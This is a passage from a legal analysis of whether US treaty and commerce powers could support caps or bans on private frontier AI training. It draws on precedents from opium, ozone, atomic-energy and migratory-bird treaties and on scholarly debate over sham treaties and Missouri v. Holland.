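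Congress named the treaties it was carrying out in the Opium Poppy Control Act of 1942. *How the Cultivation Began and Ended* (1950), a history of the dispute that followed, explains why Congress acted. Before the war, American bakers imported their poppy seed from Europe. When the war cut off the supply, the price rose from 7 cents a pound to 50 cents or more, and California farmers began planting the crop. The plant that yields the seed also yields opium. The new law banned growing it without a federal license, and the Narcotics Bureau did not expect to grant any. Some of the farmers planted again despite the law, with permits from California, and sued when federal agents moved to destroy the crop.

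In *Stutz v. Bureau of Narcotics* (1944), the federal district court for the Northern District of California ruled against the farmers, who had argued that the Constitution leaves the growing of food to the states. The government relied directly on the treaty power, and the three judges agreed. They reasoned that the poppy is easy to grow and hard to detect, and that a grower could supply the illegal market "under the guise of legitimate pretenses." Although the treaties did not mention cultivation, the judges found that Congress could sensibly conclude that controlling opium meant controlling the plant.

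*Stutz* is the best judicial precedent for Design A because the farmers were selling a lawful food and meant no harm. The government stopped them because other people could make drugs from their crop, and a similar argument supports capping training runs whatever the developer intends. But the decision has serious weaknesses as authority because it comes from a trial court, the farmers did not appeal, and the judges noted that nobody questioned the power of the United States to make the drug treaties.

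Later judges have relied more on the commerce power. In 1960 Congress extended federal control over narcotics factories, and the Senate Finance Committee's *Narcotics Manufacturing Act of 1960* (1960) describes the purpose as giving "full effect to treaty obligations." The Controlled Substances Act replaced that law in 1970. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Roberto Rodriquez-Camacho* (1972), a man caught with 99 pounds of marijuana argued that Congress could not regulate drug dealing within a single state. The court upheld the Act under the commerce power, then added in a short paragraph that it was also a permissible way to carry out the Single Convention.

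### Refrigerants

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used in refrigerators and hair spray, and were mostly harmless to the people who used them. But CFCs released anywhere thin the ozone layer, which protects every country from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol therefore passes the joint-action test that distinguishes furnace emissions from steel prices, because no country could have protected the ozone layer above it by acting alone.

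The Montreal Protocol limits how much of each chemical a country may produce and consume, and lets each government divide its total among companies. The Environmental Protection Agency gave American producers allowances based on their 1986 output, then reduced those allowances. Only private companies made CFCs in the United States, so the US could meet its production limits only by restricting private companies. The Protocol is therefore a counterexample if a company argues that a treaty may restrict private industry only as a by-product of limits on governments. The Senate consented to the Protocol in 1988 by 83 votes to none.

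Still, the Montreal Protocol did not give Congress any power that it clearly lacked. Congress had authorized the EPA to regulate threats to the ozone layer in 1977, ten years before the Protocol, and the EPA used that authority for its first rules under the treaty. Congress also acted first on hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many products but warm the climate. It ordered a cut in their production in 2020, and the Senate approved the matching amendment to the Protocol in 2022. No company seems to have asked a court to hold that the Protocol exceeds the treaty power, and a company would have had little to gain from doing so, since the statutes could stand without the treaty.

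### Design A compared with these treaties

The features of Design A individually have precedents in earlier treaties. The ozone treaty caps the quantity of private production regardless of the maker's purpose, and the chemical treaty sends inspectors into private plants. A court that upheld both would have difficulty holding that a cap on private training runs was an improper subject for a treaty merely because it restrained private firms at home.

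A better argument for the company is that opium and nerve gas had already hurt a great many people when governments made treaties about them, whereas the worst dangers of frontier AI are predictions. The Montreal Protocol on ozone weakens this argument but does not defeat it. Governments signed it two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, but before the strongest evidence that CFCs had caused the hole was available. They were acting on a theory that chemists had proposed in 1974 and many companies had disputed. But the theory predicted a loss of a known gas that instruments could measure. There is no comparable measurement for a developer's loss of control over a future system.

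Farmers could plant something else and refrigerator makers found other coolants, whereas a company that wants a frontier system has no obvious substitute for a large training run. That makes the ban more burdensome, but it isn't a reason to think the subject is less international.

The poppy law also shows what might happen under Design C, the wide ban. It covered anyone who grew the plant anywhere, including immigrants from Central Europe who had long raised a few poppies in their kitchen gardens. Before the law passed, the Narcotics Bureau had known about these plots and preferred to ignore them. A student training a small model might likewise depend on officials choosing not to enforce the ban. *Stutz* would help the government defend limits on small runs, since the judges let Congress go beyond the words of the treaties to control an early step toward the danger. It would help less with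 limits on projects like the birdsong model, which is not a step toward the danger in the way that a poppy field is a step toward opium.

### Design B and the Baruch Plan

No treaty in the table creates an international monopoly like the one in Design B, but the United States once proposed one for atomic energy. On June 14, 1946, Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had appointed to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan for an International Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would have owned or managed every atomic activity that could threaten world security, beginning with the raw materials, and licensed and inspected the rest.

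Baruch built on a report from earlier that year by a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a group of advisers led by David Lilienthal. They had decided that leaving atomic plants in national hands under inspection would not work. The same uranium and plants could serve power stations or bombs, so inspectors would have had to judge the intentions of rival countries, each with a reason to get as close to a weapon as the rules allowed. This reasoning is the best answer yet to a company that asks why it can't train large systems under the same inspectors as the consortium. If an activity is dangerous whatever its declared purpose, ownership may control it better than inspection.

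The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it wanted the United States to give up its bombs first. The UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the plan at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never became a treaty.

The plan shows that the President thought the United States could make such an agreement, and Congress apparently took the possibility seriously too. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which became law seven weeks after Baruch's speech, provided that any later treaty on the subject would override conflicting provisions of the Act. But the Senate never voted on the plan, and nobody could challenge it in court. The plan also would have taken little from private companies, because the 1946 Act made the federal government the owner of fissionable material and of nearly all the plants that produced it. The Authority would mostly have replaced one public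 monopoly with another. Design B, by contrast, would take frontier training from companies that already do it and have invested heavily in it.

The Single Convention is a smaller precedent, but it is in force. A country that lets farmers grow opium poppies must set up an agency that buys the whole opium crop and controls the trade in it, and similar rules apply to cannabis. To comply, the Drug Enforcement Administration issued a rule in 2020 requiring licensed growers of marijuana for research to deliver their crops to the agency, which takes ownership. The treaty has thus given part of a private business to a public body, though an American one. Euratom, the European atomic energy community, goes further. Under its 1957 founding treaty, which the United States never joined, the community itself owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civilian industries, while the companies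 keep the right to use them.

An international owner would also face an objection unrelated to the treaty's subject, that Congress may not give its lawmaking power to others. Pennington and Zorn (2023), in *The Controlled Substances Act*, argue that section 811(d)(1) of that Act gives such power to an international body. The section requires the Attorney General to control a drug when the drug treaties require it, so a vote in a UN commission can lead to a ban in the United States. Courts have not struck the provision down, but some judges share the worry. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit refused to treat a later decision by the members of the Montreal Protocol, about exemptions for a pesticide, as law that American courts must enforce, saying that any other reading would raise serious constitutional doubts.

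Design A would have the same problem if a technical body could lower the compute cap without action by Congress. The problem would be harder to avoid under Design B, because the consortium would make daily decisions about who trains what.

### The argument from practice

The government would argue that the President and the Senate have made treaties about private production for more than a century, and that a court should not now call the subject improper. The Supreme Court gave great weight to long practice between the President and the Senate in *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), a dispute over recess appointments.

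However, that dispute was between the President and the Senate, and each had reason to resist the other. A broad treaty power helps both, at the expense of the states, the House of Representatives and the companies that a treaty restricts, so their agreement is poor evidence that they stayed within their powers. A long-standing practice can also be unconstitutional. In 1983 the Court struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel executive decisions without passing a law, even though Congress had written it into nearly 200 statutes.

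Practice has not always favored a broad treaty power. The International Labor Organization's 1919 constitution let federal countries treat some labor conventions as recommendations, largely to accommodate the United States. When the United States ratified a UN treaty against organized crime in 2005, it reserved the right not to punish some purely local conduct that federal law does not cover. American officials have thought that federalism should limit their treaty commitments, even if they didn't always think it limited their legal power to make them.

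How much this record matters depends on the test. Hollis would rely on it heavily because it shows that governments and the Senate have long shared a belief that some private production calls for international rules. Ramsey could use it as evidence of what concerns other countries. Rappaport would give it less weight because all of it is from after 1900. But even he would have to say whether the ozone treaty is valid, and the easiest argument that it is, that the harm crosses the border, would also support Design A.

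Even if a court ruled against Design A, the commerce power could still support the drug and ozone statutes, as it already has the biological weapons statute. This weakens a warning the government might make, that such a ruling would bring down the older treaties too. The President and the Senate have treated dangerous private production as a fit subject for treaties, and no court has held otherwise. But the Supreme Court has never decided the question, and in most of the cases about these statutes nobody asked a court to decide it.

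## When a treaty is a pretext for domestic regulation

A treaty is a pretext when the United States makes it to gain power over a domestic matter, not to obtain something from the other party. A company could concede that the treaties on chemical weapons, drugs and ozone were real bargains between governments but argue that an AI treaty is a pretext, because Washington already wanted to ban private AI training and went looking for a foreign government that would sign.

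Whether a treaty is a pretext depends on why the United States makes it, so even a treaty on an international subject can be one. Countries have bargained over ocean fishing for centuries. But suppose Congress refused to limit the cod catch of Massachusetts boats, and the President persuaded landlocked Switzerland to sign a treaty limiting it. Switzerland would gain nothing, and the treaty's only purpose would be to change American law.

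A treaty about how a country treats its own citizens can have a real foreign relations purpose. Henkin argued in *The Constitution, Treaties, and International Human Rights* (1968) that the United States wanted other countries to meet minimum standards partly to protect its own standards and make peace more likely. In return, it promised to meet the same standards at home. He compared such treaties to private contracts in which each party promises to do something on its own land because the other does too. He also thought that a treaty committing the United States and its trading rivals to high labor standards would affect American trade more than any treaty on shipping rules. Henkin saw the treaty power as a power over foreign relations, so for him the important question was whether a treaty has a foreign relations purpose.

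### Latvia, Canada and Zimbabwe

*The Treaty Power* (Hathaway, Amdur and colleagues, 2012) traces the debate over the power's limits back to the founding. Lawyers on all sides argue from hypothetical treaties. Ramsey's example is a treaty with a compliant Latvia, and he called such agreements "sham treaties" in a post that the Tenth Amendment Center republished.

Henkin imagined that the President and the Senate wanted one divorce law for the whole country, and that a friendly government helped by signing a "treaty" that contained it. He thought a court could call the label a sham and refuse to treat the document as law. He said a President might try this to avoid the House of Representatives or to take over a subject that belongs to the states.

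Golove made the example harder by supposing that Canada adopted the same divorce law, so that the promises looked reciprocal. He still thought the treaty would be unconstitutional if the President and the Senate wanted only to impose a divorce code they admired. He would ask whether the United States had any interest in Canada's divorce laws, and whether Canada cared enough about American ones that a concession would improve relations. If the answer to both is no, the treaty is what Henkin called a "mock-marriage." Golove left open whether courts could enforce this limit.

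The example relies on Golove's distinction between a treaty in which the United States changes its own law to get something from abroad and a pretextual treaty, in which the President and the Senate want the domestic change itself and the foreign promise is there for appearance. Nicholas Quinn Rosenkranz, a law professor who disagrees with Golove about *Missouri v. Holland*, describes the change in domestic law in nearly the same way, as something the United States gives rather than gets in a negotiation.

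Rosenkranz (2005), in *Executing the Treaty Power*, argues that *Missouri v. Holland* was wrong to let a valid treaty enlarge the powers of Congress, because that rule tempts politicians to make treaties for the extra power. His example is a federal government that wants control of family law. It could write a full family code into a self-executing treaty, but the President and two-thirds of the Senate would have to agree on every rule, and the treaty would then freeze the code in place. It would be easier to sign a treaty promising to regulate families "in a manner that best protects the institution of the family." The President and the senators would only have to agree that they wanted the power, and Congress could then write, amend and repeal family law as it pleased.

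Rosenkranz repeated the argument in a 2013 Supreme Court brief in *Bond*, where he suggested that a treaty could revive the ban on guns near schools that the Court struck down in *Lopez*. Introducing the brief in a law journal, he warned that the constitutional structure would change "at the whim of the President, the Senate, and Zimbabwe." The Zimbabwe example came from Justice Scalia, who had said at an earlier oral argument that Congress could not acquire new powers through an agreement among those three.

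Ramsey's Latvian example and Scalia's Zimbabwean example seem similar but illustrate different objections. Ramsey's objection disappears if Latvia sincerely wants the American promise. Scalia objected to the expansion of Congress's power, which would be just as great if Zimbabwe cared deeply about American schools. An AI company could therefore raise Scalia's objection against a wholly sincere treaty with China, but could raise Ramsey's only if it had evidence that the bargain was empty.

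Most scholars accept that a sham treaty would be invalid. Rosenkranz quotes a leading treatise by Laurence Tribe, which calls it "generally accepted" that a treaty must relate to foreign relations genuinely and not as a pretext. Saikrishna Prakash comes closest to dissenting in *The Boundless Treaty Power Within a Bounded Constitution*. He thinks the United States could make a treaty with Panama about neighborhood watches if the Senate unwisely consented, though he would prefer limits as a matter of policy. But in his example Panama asks for the treaty, so it is not quite a sham.

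### Was the bird treaty a pretext?

The best real candidate for a pretextual treaty is the one the Court upheld in *Missouri v. Holland*. The government made that treaty after trial courts had struck down its 1913 bird law. Golove, the decision's most thorough defender, concedes that if anyone could ever accuse the federal government of "bad faith" over a treaty, it would be over this one. Rosenkranz quotes the line as proof that the temptation he describes is real.

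Rosenkranz notes that the treaty let each government propose the necessary measures to its legislature, so the United States would have complied by sending Congress a bill, even if Congress had voted it down. Yet the Court allowed the treaty to support a statute that Congress had no duty to pass.

*Missouri v. Holland* upheld a treaty that its American supporters wanted partly to get around a limit on Congress. Holmes knew this, but he did not ask why the government had made the treaty. He cited both decisions against the 1913 law and wrote that, right or wrong, they "cannot be accepted as a test of the treaty power."

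In the migratory bird treaty, the United States agreed to closed seasons at home in exchange for closed seasons in Canada, where no act of Congress could have protected the birds. The treaty therefore easily satisfies Golove's rule, which forbids treaties made *solely* to change domestic law. A similar treaty with Portugal, protecting ducks that never go there, would have broken the rule.

The word "escape" also assumes that the limit applied to treaties. If the states' reserved powers limit Congress but not the treaty power, as Holmes held, then a government that turns to a treaty because a statute has failed is choosing a power that allows the regulation. People who think Holmes was wrong will see an evasion, but their objection is to his view of the Tenth Amendment, and they would have it whatever the government's motives.

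Missouri v. Holland gives little help to an AI company arguing pretext, because it upheld a treaty whose origin was about as suspicious as a real treaty's is likely to be. But Holmes did not discuss motive, so the decision does not establish that motive never matters.

### The Niagara reservation

The Niagara case raised a related problem, although nobody called the treaty a sham. The 1950 treaty split the water available for electricity equally between the United States and Canada, after leaving enough to keep the falls beautiful. The Senate added a reservation that left projects on the American side to Congress. Without it, the Federal Power Commission would have issued licenses under existing law. The New York Power Authority applied for a license to use all the new water, but in November 1956 the commission refused to consider the application because it considered the reservation part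 of the treaty and therefore supreme law.

In *Power Authority of the State of New York v. Federal Power Commission* (1957), Judge David Bazelon wrote the opinion setting that order aside, relying mostly on what the two governments had said. President Truman had told the Senate that how to use the American share was "entirely a domestic problem." The Senate committee agreed, and so did the State Department in its note to Canada. Truman ratified the treaty without waiting for Canada's answer. Canada then accepted the reservation because it concerned only "the internal application of the Treaty" within the United States, and the Canadian government did not send the amended text back to Parliament.

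Bazelon compared the Senate's reservation to a reply to an offer. A reply that changes the terms is a counteroffer, which the other side must accept before there is a contract. The reservation changed nothing between the two countries, so he thought it was only a statement of American policy attached to the Senate's consent. Canada's acceptance was "not so much an acceptance as a disclaimer of interest." He also cited Secretary of State Dulles, who had said that treaties could not lawfully be "used as a device to circumvent the constitutional procedures" for domestic matters. On that view, the reservation would have been invalid as a treaty provision. Bazelon avoided the constitutional question by holding that the reservation wasn't part of the treaty.

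Judge Walter Bastian dissented. He thought that if the reservation was invalid, the whole treaty was too, because the Senate would not have consented without it. But he thought the reservation was valid. Canada was short of electricity and wanted the treaty quickly, while Congress needed time to decide who should develop the American side. The reservation let the Senate approve the treaty quickly and leave that decision to Congress. In his view, a domestic clause was valid if it arose from a proper treaty subject and had international reasons behind it.

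His best precedent was the Webster-Ashburton Treaty of 1842, which settled the border between Maine and Canada. The United States agreed in the treaty to pay Maine and Massachusetts $300,000 for accepting the new line. Britain had no stake in that payment, and Lord Ashburton asked for confirmation that his government was not responsible for it. Congress paid without questioning the clause.

The example shows that a purely domestic clause can make a foreign bargain possible. If an AI treaty promised to compensate American developers, China might not care, but the promise could win the votes the treaty needed. The government would find it harder to defend a clause that burdened an American company for domestic reasons alone.

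The Niagara decision has almost no force as precedent because the U.S. Supreme Court vacated Bazelon's judgment in *American Public Power Association v. Power Authority of New York* in November 1957. According to a later Supreme Court decision about land for the same project, Congress had directed the commission to issue the license in an act of August 21, 1957, which is probably why the dispute became moot.

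Bazelon's method is still useful. He looked at public documents to learn whether the other country had any interest in the clause, and he removed the clause without canceling the treaty. But the method works only if the parties are candid. Canada said openly that it didn't care about the clause, but a country that had agreed to help with a sham would claim that it did.

### Evidence a court could use

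No court has written a test for pretext in treaties. The bird treaty, the Niagara reservation and the invented examples suggest five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Suggests a real bargain | Suggests a pretext |
|---|---|---|
| What the other party gives | Limits on its own developers, or something else of value | Nothing, or a promise that costs it nothing |
| Negotiating record | The other party asked for the American ban or bargained over its terms | American officials wrote the ban and the other party signed without comment |
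| An earlier failed bill | Opponents of the bill accept the ban once other countries are bound | The ban returns unchanged, with no new reason for it |
| Fit between ban and bargain | The ban covers what the other party wants stopped | The ban goes much further, or is so vague that Congress can do what it likes |
| Verification | Each party can check on the other | The United States never asked for a way to check |

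What the other party gives in return is the strongest evidence that a treaty is not a pretext, and it doesn't have to concern the same subject. Golove points out that a foreign government may demand a change in American domestic law in exchange for a military or economic concession. China could make a promise about trade in exchange for an American ban on AI training, and the bargain would still be genuine.

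An earlier failed bill is weaker evidence of pretext than it looks. *Missouri v. Holland* upheld a treaty made after courts had struck down a similar federal law, which is worse than a failed bill. Suppose Congress rejected the ban on superintelligent AI that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, and the President then signed a treaty with similar terms. A company would cite that sequence as evidence of pretext. But the treaty would need a statute, so the same Congress would have to vote again. If members who had opposed a ban on American companies alone voted for one that also bound Chinese companies, their votes would suggest that China's promise mattered.

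The negotiating record is likely to be incomplete, because a court would have trouble getting confidential cables about an arms-control negotiation. Bazelon had a presidential message, a committee report and an exchange of diplomatic notes, all of them public. It also does not matter much who thought of the ban first because, as Bastian wrote, who makes a proposal cannot change its subject.

Verification provisions in a treaty help the government rebut a claim of pretext more than their absence would hurt it. If the United States pays for inspectors to visit Chinese data centers, it evidently cares what happens in them. But the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and nobody thinks it was a pretext for regulating American laboratories.

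Fit is the evidence most likely to matter for an AI treaty. Rosenkranz's family-law treaty looks suspicious mainly because it is so vague. A cap of 10^24 FLOP gives Congress a specific limit to enforce. Congress would have much more room to legislate under a promise to prevent whatever might "materially advance" the development of superintelligence, as in the draft treaty on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. That draft is broad for an honest reason, but a President who wanted open-ended control of the industry could choose the same words.

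Congress can also use a treaty made in good faith as a pretext for domestic regulation. The Supreme Court struck down the Religious Freedom Restoration Act as applied to the states in 1997 and part of the Violence Against Women Act in 2000. Rosenkranz lists scholars who suggested that Congress could pass both again to implement the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. One of them, Gerald Neuman, later accepted that a court would probably reject an identical religious freedom law as "a subterfuge." If Congress used a treaty on training runs to regulate what chatbots may say about elections, the statute would be pretextual, but the treaty could still be valid.

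### The case against judging motive

Rosenkranz fears pretextual treaties more than most people do, but he thinks a rule against bad motives wouldn't solve the problem. His first objection is that a group doesn't have a motive. Of sixty-seven senators who vote for an AI treaty, some might fear China, while others might dislike technology companies, worry about jobs or want to please the President. He accepts that courts look for bad purposes elsewhere, as when a law discriminates by race. But he thinks it is naive to ask legislators to put aside their desire for power, though reasonable to ask them to put aside racism.

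He also cites the Third Restatement, under which countries may agree on any matter that concerns them and international law does not examine their motives. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the passage ends by tying American agreements to the country's "national interests in relations with other nations." A treaty that served no such interest would fall outside even that broad description.

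Rosenkranz's best objection is that nobody can draw a clear line between proper and improper motives. Golove offers two versions of the rule. Under the broad version, a treaty is valid unless its only aim was to change domestic law. Rosenkranz replies that there will almost always be some foreign policy reason for a treaty, especially since Golove counts showing the country's good faith as one. Under the strict version, the President and the Senate must also think of themselves as agents of Congress and weigh how far the treaty departs from the domestic law they would want. Rosenkranz answers that loyal agents of Congress would be happy to increase its power.

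He would therefore overrule *Missouri v. Holland* on this point, so that no treaty could enlarge Congress's powers and the government would gain nothing from a sham treaty. But this would also affect sincere treaties. His prediction that treaty-makers would try to expand federal power doesn't fit all the history either. Henkin recalls that for years after *Missouri v. Holland*, American negotiators insisted that the United States could not promise to regulate the manufacture of arms because manufacturing belonged to the states, even though the Court had already said the federal government had this power. The State Department gave up this position only in 1932.

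Courts are also cautious about judging motive in foreign affairs cases. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), challengers argued that the President had restricted entry from several mostly Muslim countries out of hostility to Muslims, quoting his own statements. The Supreme Court considered the statements but upheld the restrictions 5–4 because national security could reasonably explain them.

A company challenging a treaty as a pretext would prefer to rely on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce said that he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence suggested that he had wanted the question from the start and had looked for an agency to request it. Five justices concluded that his reason seemed contrived. A government that already wanted to regulate AI at home and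 looked for a country such as Latvia to sign a treaty would be doing much the same thing.

But the census case depended on a statute that requires federal agencies to give reasons for their decisions, and no such statute applies to the President and the Senate when they make a treaty. The case also concerned one official, whose emails and meetings the challengers could trace. An AI treaty would be closer to the entry restrictions, so a court would probably ask only whether a foreign policy reason could plausibly explain the treaty.

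The oldest answer is that the framers relied on the Senate's two-thirds vote to prevent sham treaties. Rosenkranz thinks the vote does not protect against a grab for power, because senators share in the power they vote for. His criticism is fair where a treaty gives senators power they could not get otherwise, but it has much less force for a ban on AI training. Henkin's two reasons for a sham treaty are to avoid the House and to take over a subject from the states. The first is not available, because the ban would need a statute that the House must pass. The second applies only if Congress cannot already regulate large training runs under its commerce power. A President with 67 senators and a majority of the House behind a domestic ban would have little reason to involve another country.

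Supporters might still want a treaty mainly to make the ban last, because a treaty is harder to abandon than a statute. That would be partly a domestic aim, but many governments make treaties to bind their successors, and those treaties are not considered shams if the other party also gets something.

A court could avoid most of these difficulties by using documents and conduct to determine what the parties exchanged, rather than what the senators were thinking. This test would identify a crude sham but not a clever one with a plausible treaty partner.

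### Design D

Under Design D, the ban agreed with a nominal partner, the partner gives nothing, so there is nothing to verify. The negotiating record would probably show that American officials wrote the text and the partner signed it. The answer to both of Golove's questions is no, because the United States has no interest in what the partner does about AI, and the partner doesn't care enough about American training runs for a concession to win its goodwill. Golove, Henkin and Ramsey would all have to call the treaty invalid. Prakash might uphold it because he recognizes no forbidden subjects for treaties, but he could still doubt that such a one-sided favor is an agreement.

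The government's best defense would be that every country has a stake in frontier AI. If a system that escaped its developers could kill people everywhere, Latvia's government has as much reason as China's to want American companies to stop. This is a good reason not to assume that small countries don't care, but the defense fails in Design D because the partner didn't ask for the ban and would not have noticed its absence. If Latvia had campaigned for the ban for years, the treaty would look more like the one-sided promise to Australia and would probably survive.

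The government might also say that the United States was leading by example and hoped others would join, but an ordinary statute would set the same example. The claim would be more convincing if the treaty were open to every country and the American ban began only when China joined, because the United States would then be offering a bargain rather than just announcing a rule.

Under the view most scholars share, Design D is beyond the treaty power, but a court might never hold that it is. It could uphold the implementing statute under the commerce power without ruling on the treaty, or it could accept the example-setting argument as plausible enough under the lenient approach of *Trump v. Hawaii*. No court has invalidated a treaty for pretext, and judges would look hard for another way to decide the case.

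### Design A

Under Design A, China would shut down large private training runs at home and admit inspectors, and anyone who called the treaty a pretext would have to account for that exchange. A company could show that the President had promised voters a ban before negotiations began, that a bill had failed, and that the treaty revived it. That history, which is much like the bird treaty's, would not prove that the domestic ban was the *only* aim.

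The company's more serious argument would be that China gave up little by making its promise, perhaps because it had already decided to restrict its developers or because they lacked the chips to exceed the cap. A lack of chips is unlikely to be the reason if the cap is 10^24 FLOP, since DeepSeek-V3 already exceeded that limit. A much higher cap might constrain only American companies for a few years. Even then, the United States would gain a promise about the future, as it does when a country without nuclear weapons promises never to build them.

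Pretext would be a better argument against limits that Congress adds to those in the treaty. If the treaty capped training runs at 10^24 FLOP and Congress banned private runs above 10^22, the company could ask what the stricter limit had to do with China. The government might answer that a margin makes violations easier to catch. If the government couldn't justify the stricter limit, Congress would need another source of power for it, but the cap negotiated with China would be unaffected.

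### Design B

Design B adds a multinational consortium with the exclusive right to frontier training, which invites more suspicion because someone gains from the monopoly. If the consortium built its facility in Texas and hired one American company to run it, that company's American rivals would lose their business and would argue that the treaty was a pretext for favoring one domestic company.

The government could defend American leadership as part of the bargain. The United States might refuse to give up its companies' position without a large role in what replaced them, and other members might accept this in return for a share of the technology and the right to inspect it. Countries ordinarily use treaties to win advantages for themselves. Under Golove's distinction, the United States would be obtaining its role from the other members, and the loss to private developers would be part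 of what it gave in exchange.

That defense covers choosing the United States over China or France, but not choosing one American company over another. If the other members don't care which American company runs the facility, they give nothing by agreeing to it, and Washington has only moved business from some Americans to others. A clause that named the company would resemble the Niagara reservation, and a court could do what Bazelon did, treating the clause as domestic policy and leaving the rest of the treaty in force. Congress could still choose the operator by statute, if it had the power.

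The answer changes if the other members had a reason for choosing the company, such as trusting its security more than its competitors' or wanting an operator that had accepted their inspectors before. Evidence that they had compared the candidates, or rejected one, would connect the clause to the agreement.

Putting a federal agency in charge would remove the suspicion of favoritism but raise the suspicion that the executive branch wanted control of the industry and found foreign partners to approve it. The voting rules would be the best evidence of whether that was the motive. If China and the other members could block a training run or dismiss the director, the American agency would be sharing power with them, which would be evidence against it. If the agency held a permanent majority and the other members had only seats and regular updates, the consortium would be multinational in name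 only, and this part of Design B would be hard to distinguish from Design D.

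## The implementing statute, the commerce power and what turns on the treaty question

Even if a treaty banning private training runs were a genuine bargain on a proper subject, it would almost certainly need a statute to stop an American company, and Congress would need the power to pass that statute. Vázquez, in *Missouri v. Holland's Second Holding*, points out that Justice Holmes's decision depended on two separate claims. The first is that the President and the Senate may make treaties on matters outside Congress's listed powers. The second is that Congress may then pass a law to carry out such a treaty, even if it could not have passed that law without the treaty.

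In *Bond*, Justices Scalia and Thomas rejected the claim that a treaty can expand Congress's legislative power. If they were right, the United States could validly promise China that it would ban large private training runs, but the promise would give Congress no new power to enact the ban.

### Scalia's reading of the Necessary and Proper Clause

Scalia's argument came from Rosenkranz's 2005 article. Rosenkranz called Holmes's line about implementing statutes the most important sentence in the most important case on the constitutional law of foreign affairs, and said it was wrong. Scalia added that Holmes gave no reasons or citations for it.

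The textual argument combines two clauses. Congress may pass laws necessary and proper for "carrying into Execution" the federal government's powers, which include the power of the President and the Senate "to make Treaties." Scalia concluded that Congress may pass laws that help them *make* treaties. Neither clause mentions carrying out a treaty that already exists. He compared a treaty to a contract and relied on *Patterson v. McLean Credit Union* (1989), which held that a statutory right "to make" contracts did not cover how an employer treated a worker after hiring her. On his reading, Congress could pay for negotiators, set up a commission to study a proposed agreement, or fund spies to watch the other governments' deliberations, but it could not rely on a treaty to punish a poisoner in Pennsylvania.

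Scalia also argued from the structure of the Constitution. Congress has a limited list of powers, and he thought *Missouri v. Holland* left it "only one treaty away from acquiring a general police power." He imagined the United States joining an Antipolygamy Convention and Congress then barring a man with several wives from inheriting when one of them died without a will. In *The Federalist* No. 33, Hamilton had used federal interference with state inheritance law as an example of something Congress plainly could not do.

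The government replied that this made no sense if a self-executing treaty could regulate the same subjects without any statute. Scalia thought the distinction sensible because a vague treaty would otherwise let Congress write and rewrite the details itself, as in Rosenkranz's family-law example.

Under Scalia's view, Congress could still keep the United States' treaty promises by using its other powers, such as the power over commerce.

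### Replies to Scalia

Golove and Lederman object that for more than two centuries nobody took this argument seriously, not even people who badly wanted a narrower treaty power. The Court had unanimously rejected the idea behind it in *Neely v. Henkel* (1901), a case about extraditing an American to Cuba. They think Holmes gave no reasons because the point was settled. Congress had passed laws to implement treaties since the founding, and its members argued about which laws were needed, not about whether it could pass any.

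Scalia's one answer to this history was to quote a 1915 treatise by Henry St. George Tucker, who warned that the American system of government "would soon topple and fall" if a treaty could give Congress powers that the framers had left out. So at least one scholar disputed the point before 1920, though Tucker's warning was about the limits on Congress, not the word "make."

Golove and Lederman also warn that Scalia's method would cast doubt on a large part of federal law. The Constitution lets Congress "establish Post Offices," for example, and Congress has always punished people who steal letters, although punishing theft does not establish a post office. Chief Justice John Marshall used this example in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) to show that the Necessary and Proper Clause needs a generous reading. Scalia cited the same case for Marshall's remark that the clause cannot create a great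 independent power. He could reply that control over all of domestic life is a much greater power than protecting the mail, but that reply relies on his structural argument rather than on the word "make."

The drafting history doesn't settle the question. Henkin believed that an early draft of the clause had expressly covered enforcing treaties and that the framers cut the words as unnecessary. Rosenkranz showed that the words came from a different clause, about calling out the militia. But the reason for the cut is still awkward for his argument. Gouverneur Morris, who proposed it, said that treaties would be laws, so a power to execute the laws already covered them.

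The best reply to Scalia's textual argument is Ramsey (2015), *Congress's Limited Power to Enforce Treaties*. Ramsey argues that making treaties and enforcing them can't be separated, because a country that doesn't keep its treaties will find it harder to make new ones. A law that enforces one treaty therefore helps the President make the next. The framers knew this from experience with the Articles of Confederation, and Ramsey doubts that they would have accepted treaties that the national government had no sure way to enforce. He also thinks Scalia overstated the danger, since every treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators.

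Independence Institute's *How much authority does Congress have under the treaty power* offers another textual argument for Congress's power to implement treaties. The President must take care that the laws are faithfully executed, treaties are part of the supreme law, and Congress may pass laws to help the President carry out that duty. This argument works well for self-executing treaties but less well for those that need a statute, because the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* that the President alone cannot turn such a treaty into domestic law.

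Dodge emphasizes that Congress has other powers. He and Sarah Cleveland, another law professor, argue that the chemical weapons statute also rests on Congress's power to define and punish offenses against the law of nations. That power would be harder to use for AI. Nations had condemned poison gas for decades before the 1993 Convention, but a large training run would be an offense only because the new treaty made it one.

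Ramsey does share Scalia's worry that if judges let Congress decide what a treaty means and what enforcing it requires, Congress could claim powers that the President and the Senate never agreed to. He would have courts read the treaty for themselves, presume that it does not cover purely domestic matters, and ask whether state law could carry it out. He thinks the chemical weapons statute was unconstitutional as applied to Bond, partly because Pennsylvania could have punished her.

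A ban on large training runs would probably survive Ramsey's review. A treaty that stated a compute limit would leave little room for a presumption about what it covered, and no ordinary state law stops a company from training a model. His review would be a bigger obstacle to any limits Congress added beyond those in the treaty.

### *Holland* in the Supreme Court since *Bond*

The Court returned to Holmes's claim about Congress in 2023, in a case about adoption. Texas and several families had challenged the Indian Child Welfare Act, which sets rules that state courts must follow in custody cases involving Native American children. According to SCOTUSblog's *Haaland v. Brackeen*, the Court upheld the Act by seven votes to two, in an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett.

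In *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), the Supreme Court listed the treaty power among several sources of Congress's authority over Native American affairs. The Court said that the power "does not literally authorize Congress to act legislatively," but that treaties made under it can let Congress deal with matters it otherwise could not. It was quoting *United States v. Lara* (2004), which had drawn on *Missouri v. Holland* for the second point.

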